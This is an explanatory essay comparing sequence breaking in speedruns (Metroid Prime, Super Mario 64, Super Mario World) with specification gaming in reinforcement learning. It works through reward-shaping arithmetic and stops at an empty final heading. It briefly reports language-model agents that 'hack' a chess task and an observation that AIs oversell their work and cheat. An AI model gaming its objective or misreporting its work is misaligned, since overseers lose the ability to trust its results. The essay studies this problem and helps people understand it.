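# Sequence Breaking in Speedrunning as a Model for Specification Gaming by AI Agents

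## What are sequence breaking and specification gaming?

Sequence breaking means playing a video game out of the order its designer intended, or skipping a step the designer meant to be compulsory, in ways the game's program allows. Players do it most often in speedruns, which are attempts to finish a game as fast as possible. Specification gaming occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system satisfies the literal objective its designer wrote down without achieving the outcome the designer wanted. Several writers on AI safety have noted the resemblance. It is less clear whether specification gaming is a form of sequence breaking, because a speedrunner usually knows what the designer intended, while an AI system may lack that information.

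### Speedruns and their categories

A speedrun is an attempt to complete a game, or a defined part of it, as fast as possible under rules that a community of players has agreed on. The practice took its modern form in the 1990s, when games began to record players' times. *Doom* (1993) included target times for its levels and let players save a performance as a small file of their inputs, which others could download and watch in the game. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to speedrunning for AI researchers, reports more than 5.4 million runs on speedrun.com, the most popular speedrunning site.

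By the usual convention, as Cook and colleagues describe it, a game is complete when the credits roll or when the player loses control for the last time. The media scholar Scully-Blaker, in *A Practiced Practice* (2014), measures from the first necessary button press to the last. Neither definition requires anything in particular to happen in between. In *Pokémon Yellow*, the player is supposed to catch creatures and defeat every other trainer. In one glitched run that Scully-Blaker describes, the player's character walks out of his house and arrives in the Hall of Fame, where the game records his victory although he owns no Pokémon and the in-game clock reads 0:00.

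Runners divide their attempts into categories so that they can compare similar runs. The most permissive category is any%, which allows any way of finishing the game that its rules do not ban. A 100% run must also complete most of the optional objectives, which in *Super Metroid* means collecting every item. A glitchless run may not use anything the community classes as a glitch, meaning an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, such as passing through a solid wall. People disagree about what counts as a glitch, and Ricksand points out in *Game Studies* that Scully-Blaker never defines the "game-breaking" glitches on which his classification of runs depends.

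Many categories are specific to one game. *Super Mario 64*, for example, has separate categories for collecting 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. A category typically becomes official once several runners want to compete in it, and the list changes over time. Opinions about what is fair also change. Twin Galaxies, an early keeper of video game records, did not allow glitches or sequence breaks, which became common only after runners set up their own leaderboards. Leaderboards for the same game can therefore differ on whether they accept a run that uses a particular trick.

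In a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), by contrast, a person composes the inputs frame by frame in advance and software replays them. The timing is superhuman, but Cook and colleagues stress that people make these runs by hand, without any search by AI.

### Where the name came from

In the exploration game *Metroid Prime* (2002), each new piece of equipment lets the player reach more areas. Its designers placed a boss called Thardus in front of two such pieces, the Ice Beam and the Gravity Suit. On 18 January 2003, a player named Steven Banks got both without fighting Thardus first, and he posted the discovery on the game's GameFAQs message board.

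The thread's title is often given as "Gravity Suit and Ice Beam before Thardus", but a copy dated 27 January 2003 has "Ice Beam + Gravity Suit before Thardus using Triple Jump". By 11 February, the discussion was in its fourth version, titled "Metroid Prime Sequence Breaking", with a note that it had previously been "Ice+Grav before Thardus". The term "sequence breaking" had caught on within 24 days of the feat, and players now use it for unintended shortcuts in any game.

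The fan site Metroid 2002 collected the tricks that followed. Metroid 2002's *Ice Beam Before Thardus* thanks five players and explains how to climb a track in the wall without the item normally required. Metroid 2002's *An Introduction to Sequence Breaking* defines the practice as doing things "the developers probably didn't intend". The word "probably" is appropriate because players rarely have a document that sets out the compulsory order of a game. They infer the order from the game. If a track is out of reach until the player finds a certain item, for example, then presumably the item should come first. This inference can be wrong because some designers now build games with sequence breaking in mind, and a shortcut that the designer planned is arguably part of the intended route.

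Some players break the sequence for reasons other than speed, such as finishing with as few items as possible, making the game harder, or getting a useful item early. Not every speedrun contains a sequence break, since a runner can follow the intended route and execute it extremely well.

Spectators sometimes call this cheating. Scully-Blaker replies by distinguishing implicit rules, which a player assumes because the game's world seems whole, from explicit rules, which actually govern what happens. A player of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* assumes that nobody can walk through a closed door, but a properly timed sideways hop will get a player through one of them. A runner who does this violates the implicit rule, but on Scully-Blaker's account no one can break an explicit rule, because the explicit rules permit whatever the program lets happen. This argument shows that the runner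 did nothing to the program, but it leaves open whether the runner did what the designer was asking for.

### Reinforcement learning in a small game

Much of the early evidence about specification gaming comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training a program, called an agent, to become more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. An invented game, small enough to describe completely, illustrates the parts of RL.

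In a simple example, an agent starts on square 4 of a corridor of seven squares, numbered from left to right. A key is on square 1, a locked door is between squares 5 and 6, and the exit is square 7. The agent can step left, step right or jump right, and each action moves it by one square. It earns 20 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 point for every move. The designer intends the agent to go left for the key, come back, open the door and leave.

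The environment is everything the agent acts in:

- **The states.** A state here is the agent's square together with whether it holds the key, which makes fourteen combinations.
- **The actions.** There are three.
- **The rule that turns one state into the next.** Stepping right from square 2, for example, puts the agent on square 3.
- **The reward.** This is the points.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Suppose that before training it picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3. Training consists of many attempts, and nobody shows the agent the route. In one common method, the training program compares the points from each attempt with the recent average. If the attempt did better, the program makes the agent's actions slightly more probable in the states where it took them, and if the attempt did worse, slightly less probable.

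The intended route takes nine moves, three to the key and six to the exit, so it earns 20 − 9 = 11 points. Suppose the programmer mistakenly made the door check for the key when the agent steps into it but not when it jumps. The agent can then step right, jump through the door and step right again, which takes three moves and earns 20 − 3 = 17 points.

An untrained agent is also much more likely to find the shortcut by chance than the intended route. The first and third moves can each be a step or a jump, but the second must be a jump, so the agent leaves by the shortcut in its first three moves with probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 15 per cent. The probability that it walks the intended route without a wasted move is (1/3)³ × (2/3)⁶, or about 0.3 per cent. Training will very probably produce an agent that takes the shortcut.

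A speedrunner watching the trained agent would recognise a sequence break. But the fourteen states contain no information about the door's purpose, so the policy cannot take it into account.

The shortcut exists only because the designer included jumping in the list of actions, and such lists are often narrower than what a human player can do. For example, speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the frame rate limit, but Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has been able to change a game's settings.

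### Specification gaming

The definition of specification gaming at the top of this section follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind. The article defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One example is a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies a classmate's answers. Another is an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward, instead of doing the difficult task of picking it up and placing it on the blue one. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming.

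They use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward. This includes the case of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, even though it exploited a bug in the simulator. The corridor could count for the same reason, since its points reward a quick exit, as the designer intended, and the mistake is in the door. The comparison with games depends on this broad definition, because skipping Thardus exploits the way the game's world works and has nothing to do with a badly chosen score.

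Whether a given behaviour is specification gaming depends on what somebody wanted from it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a researcher using Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can solve hard tasks, finding a loophole is a good sign. But someone who wants Lego blocks stacked has not got what they wanted if the agent only flips one over. A surprising solution can also be welcome. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, so nobody can classify a strange solution just by watching it.

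Specification gaming is also called "reward hacking" when the objective is a reward, as in reinforcement learning. Usage has since spread to language models, which people now use as agents. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, a 2025 paper, applies both "specification gaming" and "hack" to models that were told to win against a chess engine, some of which often resorted to something other than normal play. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that AIs still often oversell their work and cheat, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. That report is based on its writer's own experience of using AIs, not on a controlled test.

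### Is one a case of the other?

The two definitions overlap but are not the same. A player who skips Thardus misses a step but still reaches the end of *Metroid Prime*. The Lego agent did not reach the intended end, because it never stacked the blocks. On a strict reading, flipping the block is therefore specification gaming but not a sequence break. The jump through the door is clearly a sequence break, and whether it is also specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer only wanted an agent that gets out quickly, the jump is a good solution. If the corridor was meant as an exercise in fetching keys, the agent has gamed the specification.

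Speedrunners also have two specifications to consider, how the developers meant the game to be played and the rules of the leaderboard. An any% run that skips a boss fully satisfies the leaderboard rules despite departing from what the developers intended, so other runners applaud it. An agent in training has no comparable community to approve of its exploit. Usually the people who wrote its objective are the same people whose intention the objective failed to capture.

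Both definitions refer only to the designer's intention, not to the player's or agent's. But Banks's post was news because he and his readers knew that Thardus was supposed to come first. If breaking a sequence requires knowing that there is one, the corridor agent did not break one, and only its path resembles a speedrunner's. If leaving the designer's route is enough, the agent did break a sequence, but so would a player who fell through the floor by accident.

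There is no settled theory for choosing between these readings, and the comparison appears mostly in essays and forum posts. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Jay Bailey suggested that the more convoluted speedrun glitches help build intuition for what a powerful optimiser might do. One reply denied the analogy and another defended it. *Speedrun ruiner research idea* proposes software that would detect glitches in any game, on the premise that a player who "broke the game" is like an agent that "broke our sim". Cold Takes' *Tool assisted speedrunning* makes a related comparison between the hunt for exploitable edge cases and science, but does not discuss AI agents.

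Academic work offers little more. Cook and colleagues describe speedrunning as "largely untouched by game AI research". The exceptions they found include an attempt to formalise routing (choosing what to do in a run and in what order) and an RL agent trained for *Pac-Man* speedruns. Most scholarship on speedrunning is sociological. Cook and colleagues' own experiments concern how AI might help runners find new tricks, not why agents find tricks that nobody asked for.

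## How does a sequence break work inside a game?

*Metroid Prime* gives the player the Ice Beam whether or not they have beaten the boss Thardus. The designers relied on obstacles on the way to the beam to make the player fight Thardus first. Many games keep their events in order indirectly like this. The program runs many small checks for things that usually accompany progress, and a sequence break gets past a check without that progress.

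### How a game keeps its events in order

Some barriers in a game stop players only by distance. In *Metroid Prime*, the heroine, Samus, can curl into a ball, and an upgrade called the Spider Ball lets her cling to tracks and roll up walls in that form. Players without the upgrade cannot enter a tunnel at the top of such a track because it is too high to reach.

Doors usually check a more definite condition. In *Super Mario 64*, Mario collects stars, and some doors in the castle compare his total with a fixed number. Super Mario Wiki's *Mushroom Castle (Super Mario 64)* lists a one-star door on the way to the level Whomp's Fortress and a three-star door on the way to Cool, Cool Mountain. Many doors in *Metroid Prime* check which weapon hit them. A purple door, for example, opens only to the Wave Beam.

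A trigger is an invisible region of space. When the player's character enters it, the game starts an event, such as a boss fight, or changes what a room contains. *Submission #5200* (itsPersonnal, 2016), the notes to a tool-assisted run of *Metroid Prime*, describes a trigger partway down a tower that changes the state of another room, the Sunchamber. If Samus uncurls from ball form on exactly the right frame, she can touch the trigger and jump back up, then get an artifact without two upgrades that it normally requires.

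Finally, the program tests a character's movement against collision surfaces, such as walls and floors, which are separate from the picture on the screen and do not have to match it. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)*, a wiki page on the game's faults, mentions a clock pendulum whose top end is inside a box. Mario can grab it with a precise jump, although nothing on the screen suggests that he could.

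All these checks are substitutes for what the designer cared about. One door in *Metroid Prime* opens to a missile, and players normally get their first missiles by fighting a machine called the Hive Mecha. But according to Metroid 2002, a player who already has the Space Jump Boots, which allow a second jump in mid-air, can get a pack of five missiles elsewhere and skip the fight. Those missiles also open the door, so the check was sufficient only as long as the designers were right about where a player could have been.

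### Getting to a place too early

The route to the Ice Beam starts in the Furnace, a room where a Spider Ball track runs up to a small tunnel. Samus gets the Spider Ball by beating Thardus, so she should not be able to reach the tunnel until then. Metroid 2002 describes two ways to get up there without the Spider Ball.

One way uses the small bombs that Samus can lay in ball form, whose blasts lift her off the ground. A single blast does not lift her high enough, but a player who times a series of bombs correctly can climb from one blast to the next. Just before the sixth bomb goes off, the player presses against the track, and the ball goes into the tunnel.

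The other way is much easier. The player faces the track, turned slightly left so that the track fills the right half of the view, and double jumps into it. Samus gets stuck against the track in mid-air. She can then jump again as if she were standing on the ground, land on the lip of the tunnel and curl up.

Past the tunnel, Samus needs the Wave Beam to open a purple door, which leads to a hall with another Spider Ball track. She avoids this track by jumping onto a small post that sticks out of a reflective disc, and from there to the ledge where the track ends. She then collects the Ice Beam in the normal way, which lets her get the Gravity Suit.

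According to Metroid 2002's *Gravity Suit Before Thardus*, a player who now enters Thardus's cave by the back way finds the boss lying lifeless, probably because the trigger for the fight is near the front entrance. Samus can walk into him and take damage, but he does not move. When the player starts the fight, the introductory scenes show her in a suit she should not have yet. In ball form she keeps the colours of her old suit until she picks up the Spider Ball.

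SDA Knowledge Base's *Metroid Prime/Skipping Items* adds that the best weapon against Thardus is the Plasma Beam, which players on the intended route never have in that fight. Perhaps the developers foresaw players arriving with it, or they may have given every boss a damage value for every weapon without considering whether players could have it in that fight.

A player can get the Space Jump Boots first by using a technique called the dash jump. When Samus locks her view onto a target and jumps sideways, the program gives her a burst of speed and removes it shortly afterwards. A player who releases the lock at the right moment keeps the speed, as itsPersonnal explains. From the back of her ship, Samus can lock onto a distant plant, dash, release the lock and fly across to a ledge that leads to the boots.

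Later releases of the game allow the dash only when the target is an enemy. In those versions, according to Metroid 2002, the player finds an enemy in a nearby room, locks onto it, and walks backwards to the ship without losing the lock.

The developers dealt with the Furnace more directly. Wikitroid, a fan encyclopedia, reports that in *Metroid Prime Trilogy* an invisible wall blocks the tunnel until Samus collects the Spider Ball. In the original game, she could enter the tunnel without the item if she could get up there.

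### Leaving the map

Players of the *Metroid Prime* games also found ways to get outside the rooms, into a space they call a "secret world". Alastair Campbell, who used it in a run of *Metroid Prime 2* published by Speed Demos Archive, thought the name wholly inappropriate for "a hole in the game's scenic collision detection".

Some of these holes exist from the start, and the player has to make others. Metroid 2002's *Secret Worlds* gives steps for making one in a room called Frigate Crash Site. The method works because the program keeps two rooms in memory and, whenever a door closes, partly unloads the one that the map shows Samus is not in.

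1. The player goes through the door into the next room, a tunnel, and comes back only just far enough to be standing in the Crash Site. The map still shows the tunnel, because the trigger that updates it does not quite line up with the door.
2. The door now has to close, but walking away from it would correct the map. Doors also close when Samus jumps above them, so the player does a low double jump on the spot.
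3. The program unloads part of the room Samus is standing in. The textures disappear and the walls become sticky.
4. In ball form, the player boosts against a sticky wall over and over again until the ball breaks loose at great speed. If the surfaces nearby deflect it upwards, it flies out of the room.

Moving around outside the rooms is awkward because, as Chozopedia explains, every collision surface in the game behaves as expected on the inside but is sticky on the outside. Players therefore look for edges and wall tops where Samus can stand normally. The next room may not be loaded either, since the game loads rooms only when it needs them. *Wallcrawling Guide For Dummies*, published in 2005 on the fan site Samus.co.uk, tells the player to stand above or below a door on the outside, shoot it until it turns grey, and then jump or fall against it until the room behind it appears. The guide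 warns that nothing works every time. *Wallcrawling*, on the same site, counted 19 rooms that a player could get out of.

Once a player is outside the walls, most of the devices that enforce a game's intended order stop mattering. *Ice Beam Before Flaahgra* describes a way round a purple door without the Wave Beam, which lets the player get the Ice Beam before fighting Flaahgra, a boss who comes even earlier than Thardus. In Campbell's run, a gate was meant to stay shut until he had the right translator. He went round it outside the walls, beat the boss on the other side, took the Spider Ball and left the same way. Later he crawled past another boss, Quadraxis, which let him skip two more items.

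The gate worked throughout, but it only closed a doorway, and the designers had assumed that anyone going to the other side would use that doorway. Speed Demos Archive did not accept out-of-bounds runs when Campbell made the run in 2006, but it later gave them their own category.

### Outrunning a check

Near the end of *Super Mario 64*, a staircase leads up to the last level. A player with fewer than 70 stars can climb it forever without reaching the top. Ukikipedia's *Instant warp* describes a special floor in the stairs. When Mario passes above it, the program moves him back down the stairs, 205 units vertically and 410 horizontally. It moves the camera with him, so the player does not notice.

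Mario gets past with a backwards long jump. When he starts a long jump, the code printed on The Cutting Room Floor multiplies his horizontal speed by 1.5 and then, if the result is greater than 48, sets it to 48. A forward speed of 40 becomes 60, which the cap reduces to 48. Backward speed is negative, so −40 becomes −60, and the cap does nothing because −60 is not greater than 48.

This does not explain why the trick fails on flat ground, where a player can jump backwards for hours without getting any faster. Ready Steady Yeti put that question to a forum for makers of tool-assisted runs, and another member, MKDasher, answered with the formulas. For every frame that Mario spends in the air moving backwards faster than 16, three things happen to his backward speed:

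- ordinary drag takes off 0.35;
- the control stick, held fully back, adds 1.5;
- a further brake takes off 2.

Altogether he loses 0.85 of speed per frame. If he takes off backwards at a speed of 16, the jump raises it to 24, but within about ten frames in the air he is back to 16, so he lands with no extra speed.

On stairs, the ground behind Mario is higher than the ground he jumped from, so he lands almost at once and can jump again before the brake slows him much. If he spends only one frame in the air each time, a backward speed of *v* before a jump becomes 1.5*v* − 0.85 after it. Starting from 16, his speed after each jump is about 23, 34, 50, 74, 110, 165, 246, 368 and 551. This agrees with the gain of 45 to 50 per cent per jump given in Ukikipedia's *Backwards Long Jump*. Human players are less efficient, and one member of the forum described a couple of dozen jumps in a second or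 two. Slopes, rising lifts and low ceilings also work, because they cut the jump short too.

Speed in the game is distance per frame. The program calculates a new position for Mario on each frame instead of moving him continuously, so if he is fast enough, he can be in front of a trigger on one frame and behind it on the next. Errors Wiki's *Backwards Long Jump Trick* gives this as the reason he reaches the top of the stairs, and says he needs a speed of about 400. That is close to the 410 units that the special floor moves him back, so another possible explanation is that he gains more ground in a frame than he loses. Ukikipedia says that a fast enough Mario can also get past a loading zone, where the program swaps one part of a level for another, without activating it.

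The designers did limit backward speed, with a brake that works if Mario stays in the air long enough. *History of The Backwards Long Jump* traces the trick to *Club Nintendo*, Nintendo's magazine for Latin American players, where two readers explained in November 2000 how to finish the game with 50 stars. After a player posted the trick online in 2003, others found that it also gets Mario through the door that requires 50 stars. Nintendo removed the fault in a later Japanese release.

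### Jumping to the credits

In the examples so far, the player's character still has to travel to the end of the game, but a player can finish *Super Mario World* without doing that. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which SethBling finished the game in 45 seconds without completing a single level.

A running game keeps everything in memory as numbers, including the positions of objects and the addresses of the program's own routines. Nothing in memory marks which of these a number stands for. SethBling spends the run in the first level, jumping and throwing shells until certain objects are in the right places to the pixel. This leaves a number in memory that is the address of the routine that shows the closing credits.

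SethBling then triggers a fault in how the game loads its moving objects. Forward and colleagues compare it to a heap overflow, a common security hole in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The fault makes the processor jump to the address he has prepared. The credits then roll, which by convention counts as completing the game.

The gates and bosses in *Super Mario World* played no part in this because the program never reached the code for them. The player entered numbers by throwing shells. A tool-assisted demonstration at a speedrunning event later used similar faults to reprogram the running game into a version of *Super Mario Maker*.

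### Two sets of rules

Scully-Blaker distinguishes implicit rules, which players assume, from explicit rules, which the program enforces. This distinction fits these cases well. He observes that explicit rules tend to be much harder to put into words. For the door in the Temple of Time in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, the explicit rule is that nobody can usually pass through, except that a sideways hop can push the hero, Link, slightly into the wall. From there he can jump to the other side, which skips three dungeons.

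The stairs in *Super Mario 64* have a similar pair of rules. They send back anyone who has fewer than 70 stars and crosses them at less than a certain speed, but a player assumes that the last level simply requires 70 stars. Scully-Blaker thinks that runners often know a game's explicit rules better than its designers do once the game has been out long enough.

Implicit rules are harder to pin down than he suggests. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand asks who the "average player" is, since that player's assumptions define the rules, and whether the rules change as new people take up the game. He also notes that one dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of solid-looking walls that the player has to walk through to progress. Someone who has finished that dungeon has good reason to try walking through other walls.

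Explicit rules have the opposite problem of allowing too much. If they permit whatever the code permits, they permit the cheat codes that the programmers put in, which speedrunners reject. The *Super Mario World* run is a more extreme case, because the player can make the processor jump to a routine of their choosing. "Whatever the program lets happen" then covers nearly everything and describes little that is specific to *Super Mario World*.

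### Glitches and exploits

For this reason Ricksand prefers a different pair of terms, "glitch" and "exploit", which he takes from the YouTuber EZScape. A glitch starts from an unintended mechanic, such as Link's ability to clip through walls in *Ocarina of Time*. An exploit is an intended mechanic with an unintended result.

Deathwarping is an exploit. When Link dies, the program revives him at one of several fixed places, so a player with a long way to go can let him die on purpose so that he reappears near the next objective. The program does exactly what its developers intended, but they did not think of dying as a means of transport. Ricksand gives other examples. Link can run straight across lava and accept a little damage instead of jumping from platform to platform, or he can carry a bomb off a ledge so that the explosion throws him further than he could jump.

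One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the trick depends on the program failing to detect an event. Ricksand compares deathwarping with a trick in *The Wind Waker*, a later *Zelda* game, in which Link's health falls to zero but he picks up a healing item before the program registers his death. That trick works only if the program fails to detect the death, whereas a deathwarp requires the program to detect it.

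A sequence break can come from an exploit or a glitch, and Ricksand stresses that doing things out of order is not in itself a glitch. In the Furnace, Samus can reach the same tunnel by climbing the wall with bombs, which looks like an exploit because bombs are supposed to lift the ball, or by sticking to the track in mid-air, which looks like a glitch.

Some breaks hardly count as unintended. In *Metroid Dread*, a player can get the bombs before fighting the boss Kraid, and the bombs have a hidden use in that fight. According to Wikitroid, this suggests that the developers knew about the shortcut.

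The backwards long jump is harder to classify. Both the long jump and pulling back on the stick to slow down in mid-air are intended mechanics, but it is hard to believe that anyone intended Mario to move at 551 units per frame. Players generally call it a glitch, though they do not all use the word in the same way. A TASVideos page (2019) defines a glitch, for the purposes of that page only, as any action that abuses the game's mechanics to reach a goal. That definition would probably also cover a deathwarp.

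### What kind of mistake lets a player through?

Forward and colleagues collected 237 known glitches from a fan wiki, covering four Mario games released between 1985 and 1996. They used two standard lists of software weaknesses to match each glitch to a type of programming fault. Not every glitch in the sample helps a player skip part of a game, and some only make something look odd.

The largest group, 45 per cent, involved time and state. In these, the program does things in the wrong order, fails to clean up after an event, or acts on outdated information. In *Super Mario 64*, for example, Mario can pick up a rabbit called MIPS and stand with his back to a wall. The program checks that he is within bounds while he is holding the rabbit. When he puts it down, the program moves him back a few pixels without checking again, which can take him through a locked door. All 17 glitches of this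 type, in which something changes between the check and the use of its result, were in *Super Mario 64*.

Another 19 per cent came from poor handling of exceptional situations. In the original *Super Mario Bros.*, if Mario ends up inside a wall, the program pushes him out backwards. If he turns round just before he goes in, this safeguard pushes him the wrong way, through to the other side, and so creates the shortcut.

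Faults in handling numbers and memory made up 18 per cent, and the overflow in *Super Mario World* is of this kind. One type in the group, a range check with an upper limit but no lower one, exactly matches the missing cap on backward speed. Another 8 per cent were badly defined boundaries, where the shape or arrangement of objects lets a player into places that should be inaccessible. The standard lists had no entry for these, presumably because most software does not involve moving a character through a space. The study did not cover *Metroid Prime*, but many of that game's secret worlds seem to belong here.

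The mix of glitches changed as the games grew. In *Super Mario Bros.*, half were faults with numbers, memory and other input, and 28 per cent involved time and state. In *Super Mario 64*, the figures were 5 and 54 per cent. The older game has about 8,000 lines of code and a reconstruction of the newer one has more than 600,000, so many more things can happen in an unexpected order. The percentages are rough because Forward and colleagues worked from how the glitches look in play, without inspecting the code, and because a list kept by fans omits glitches that fans did not find or did not think worth recording.

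They also needed a category for behaviour that is "correct but surprising", in which the program probably does the right thing but the result is strange. The category contains 14 glitches. The bomb jump up the Furnace wall would fit best there, because each blast lifts the ball as the programmers intended, and they only underestimated how high a player could get that way.

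## How can a designed task differ from the rules an agent actually faces?

A sequence break is possible when the game the designers had in mind differs from the game the program runs. A task for an AI agent can go wrong in the same way. Reinforcement learning researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process, and any designed task has two of these, the one the designer imagines and the one the program carries out. Writing both in this notation lets us say where they differ.

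### Two processes for one game

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition of a Markov decision process, which has six parts. Four are familiar from the corridor with the locked door: the states, the actions, the reward for each move, and the rule that turns one state into the next. This rule is called the transition function, and in general it gives the probability of each possible next state. The other two are the starting distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state, and the discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

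"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If something in the past affects what can happen next, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, the state has to include it.

If an agent receives rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, its discounted return is γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.99 to the return on the first step and about 0.37 on the hundredth. Skalse and colleagues leave the first reward undiscounted, which divides every return by γ and does not change their ranking. The value of a policy is its average return over many attempts, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value.

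In a hypothetical game, an agent starts in one room and has to reach an exit. The designer intends it to walk through four more rooms, which takes 40 steps. But the first room's wall has a fault, and an agent that pushes against the right spot passes through and reaches the exit after 12 steps in total. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99.

The designer intended an agent that pushes against the wall to stay where it is, but in the program it comes out on the other side. The designer probably never wrote the intended process down, and training uses only the program's process.

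The two processes can differ in three places:

- **A gap in the dynamics** is a difference in what can happen. The faulty wall is an example.
- **A gap in the reward** is a difference in what earns reward. The program might pay for entering a room when the designer wants the agent to get out.
- **A gap in the measurement** is a difference between what happened and what the program recorded. Suppose the program pays the reward when a number in its memory changes from 0 to 1, and the agent can change that number from the first room in three steps. Doing so is worth 0.99³, or about 0.970, although the agent has not gone anywhere.

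In a sequence break, the program's dynamics differ from the ones the designer intended, but the goal is the same. An agent that goes through the wall still reaches the exit, as both the design and the program require.

*Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) similarly represents a game as a graph. Its points are events, such as getting an item, and the arrows between them are labeled with the time it takes to get from one event to the next. The runner wants the fastest path from start to finish that includes every event the category requires. A newly discovered glitch can add an arrow that was missing from everyone's graph, and runners may then have to rework the whole route. Groß and colleagues point out that such changes are hard to predict, which makes the planning problem difficult to define.

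### When a shortcut pays

The intended route is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.669, and the wall clip is worth 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so the optimal policy is to clip. The discount already makes an early exit worth more than a late one, so the agent does not need a reward for clipping or for avoiding the four rooms.

This assumes that the clip always works. If it works with probability *p* and a failure ends the attempt with no reward, it is worth 0.886*p*, which exceeds 0.669 only if *p* is above about 75.5 per cent. If a failure instead puts the agent back at the start after 12 steps, the agent can try again, and clipping is the better policy whenever *p* is above about 26 per cent.

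A speedrunner would often accept worse odds than the agent. A leaderboard shows a runner's best time, so a runner can attempt a trick that works one time in ten and restart after each failure. The agent's value is an average over all its attempts, so every failure lowers it.

The discount factor also affects whether clipping is worthwhile. At 0.999, a clip that can end the attempt has to work more than 97.2 per cent of the time, because arriving 28 steps earlier is worth much less than it is at a lower discount factor. With no discounting and no step penalty, a clip that always works is worth exactly 1, the same as the intended route, so the agent has no reason to clip. If the clip can fail and end the attempt, the intended route is better.

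In this example, the incentive to skip comes from the designer's own preference for speed. Removing that preference is a poor solution, because an agent with no incentive to hurry can wander for a thousand steps before leaving.

### Paying the agent to stay on the route

Instead, the designer could reward the agent for going the intended way. Suppose each of the four rooms has a checkpoint that gives a reward of 0.1, and an agent on the intended route reaches them at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32. An agent that goes through the wall misses all four. After discounting, the checkpoints raise the value of the intended route by about 0.328, to about 0.997. The clip's value is still 0.886, so the intended route is now optimal even though the agent can still go through the wall.

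To pay for each checkpoint only once, the program has to record which ones the agent has already reached. Suppose the programmer forgets this for the first checkpoint, and the agent can step away and trigger it again every 8 steps. Looping for ever is then worth

0.1 × (0.99⁸ + 0.99¹⁶ + 0.99²⁴ + …) = 0.1 × 0.99⁸ / (1 − 0.99⁸) ≈ 1.19.

This is more than either route to the exit is worth. Stopping later is no better, because each time the agent has just triggered the checkpoint, continuing to loop forever is worth 1.19, while going on to the exit by the intended route is worth about 0.98. The optimal policy therefore never finishes the game, much like the boat in the racing game *CoastRunners* that circled to collect bonuses.

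A smaller bonus would avoid the loop, but it also has to be large enough to deter the clip. This table gives the value of each policy when the agent can retrigger the first checkpoint:

| Bonus per checkpoint | Intended route | Wall clip | Endless loop | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.833 | 0.886 | 0.597 | Wall clip |
| 0.07 | 0.899 | 0.886 | 0.836 | Intended route |
| 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.886 | 1.194 | Endless loop |

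The intended route is optimal only if the bonus is between about 0.066 and 0.077. If the agent could retrigger the checkpoint every 4 steps, no bonus would work, because any bonus large enough to make the intended route better than the clip would make looping better than both. Making the agent more patient also makes looping more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a bonus of 0.1, looping is worth about 12.4.

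A reward that deters skipping can therefore create a loop. The designer started with a correct reward and a gap in the dynamics, changed the reward to compensate, and created a gap in the reward. This is arguably worse, because an agent that clips at least reaches the exit.

Speedrunners do not have this problem, since a loop only adds time to a run. However, it can appear in a planning program. Groß and colleagues consider scoring events, such as picking up bombs that open faster routes, by the time they might save later. They suggest lowering an event's score after each visit so that the planner does not return to it indefinitely.

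Researchers have known about such loops in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s. In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

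There is a standard way to give such hints without causing a loop, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. Adding up the discounted extras over a whole route cancels every term except those for the first and last states. If the potential is 0 at both the start and the exit, the extras add up to 0 on every route between them. An agent that loops forever from the start also gains nothing from them, because discounting shrinks the last term towards 0.

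Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with these extras exactly when it is optimal without them. In the example, the extras remove the loop but bring back the clip. The two routes are worth 0.669 and 0.886, as they were before the designer added any bonus.

No choice of potential can deter the clip, because deterring it means changing which policy is optimal, and potential-based rewards never do that. The checkpoint rewards therefore cannot be potential-based. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the process, any other kind of added reward may make the agent learn a policy that is suboptimal for the original task, so the designer has to check the rest of the game for loops.

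### When two rewards disagree

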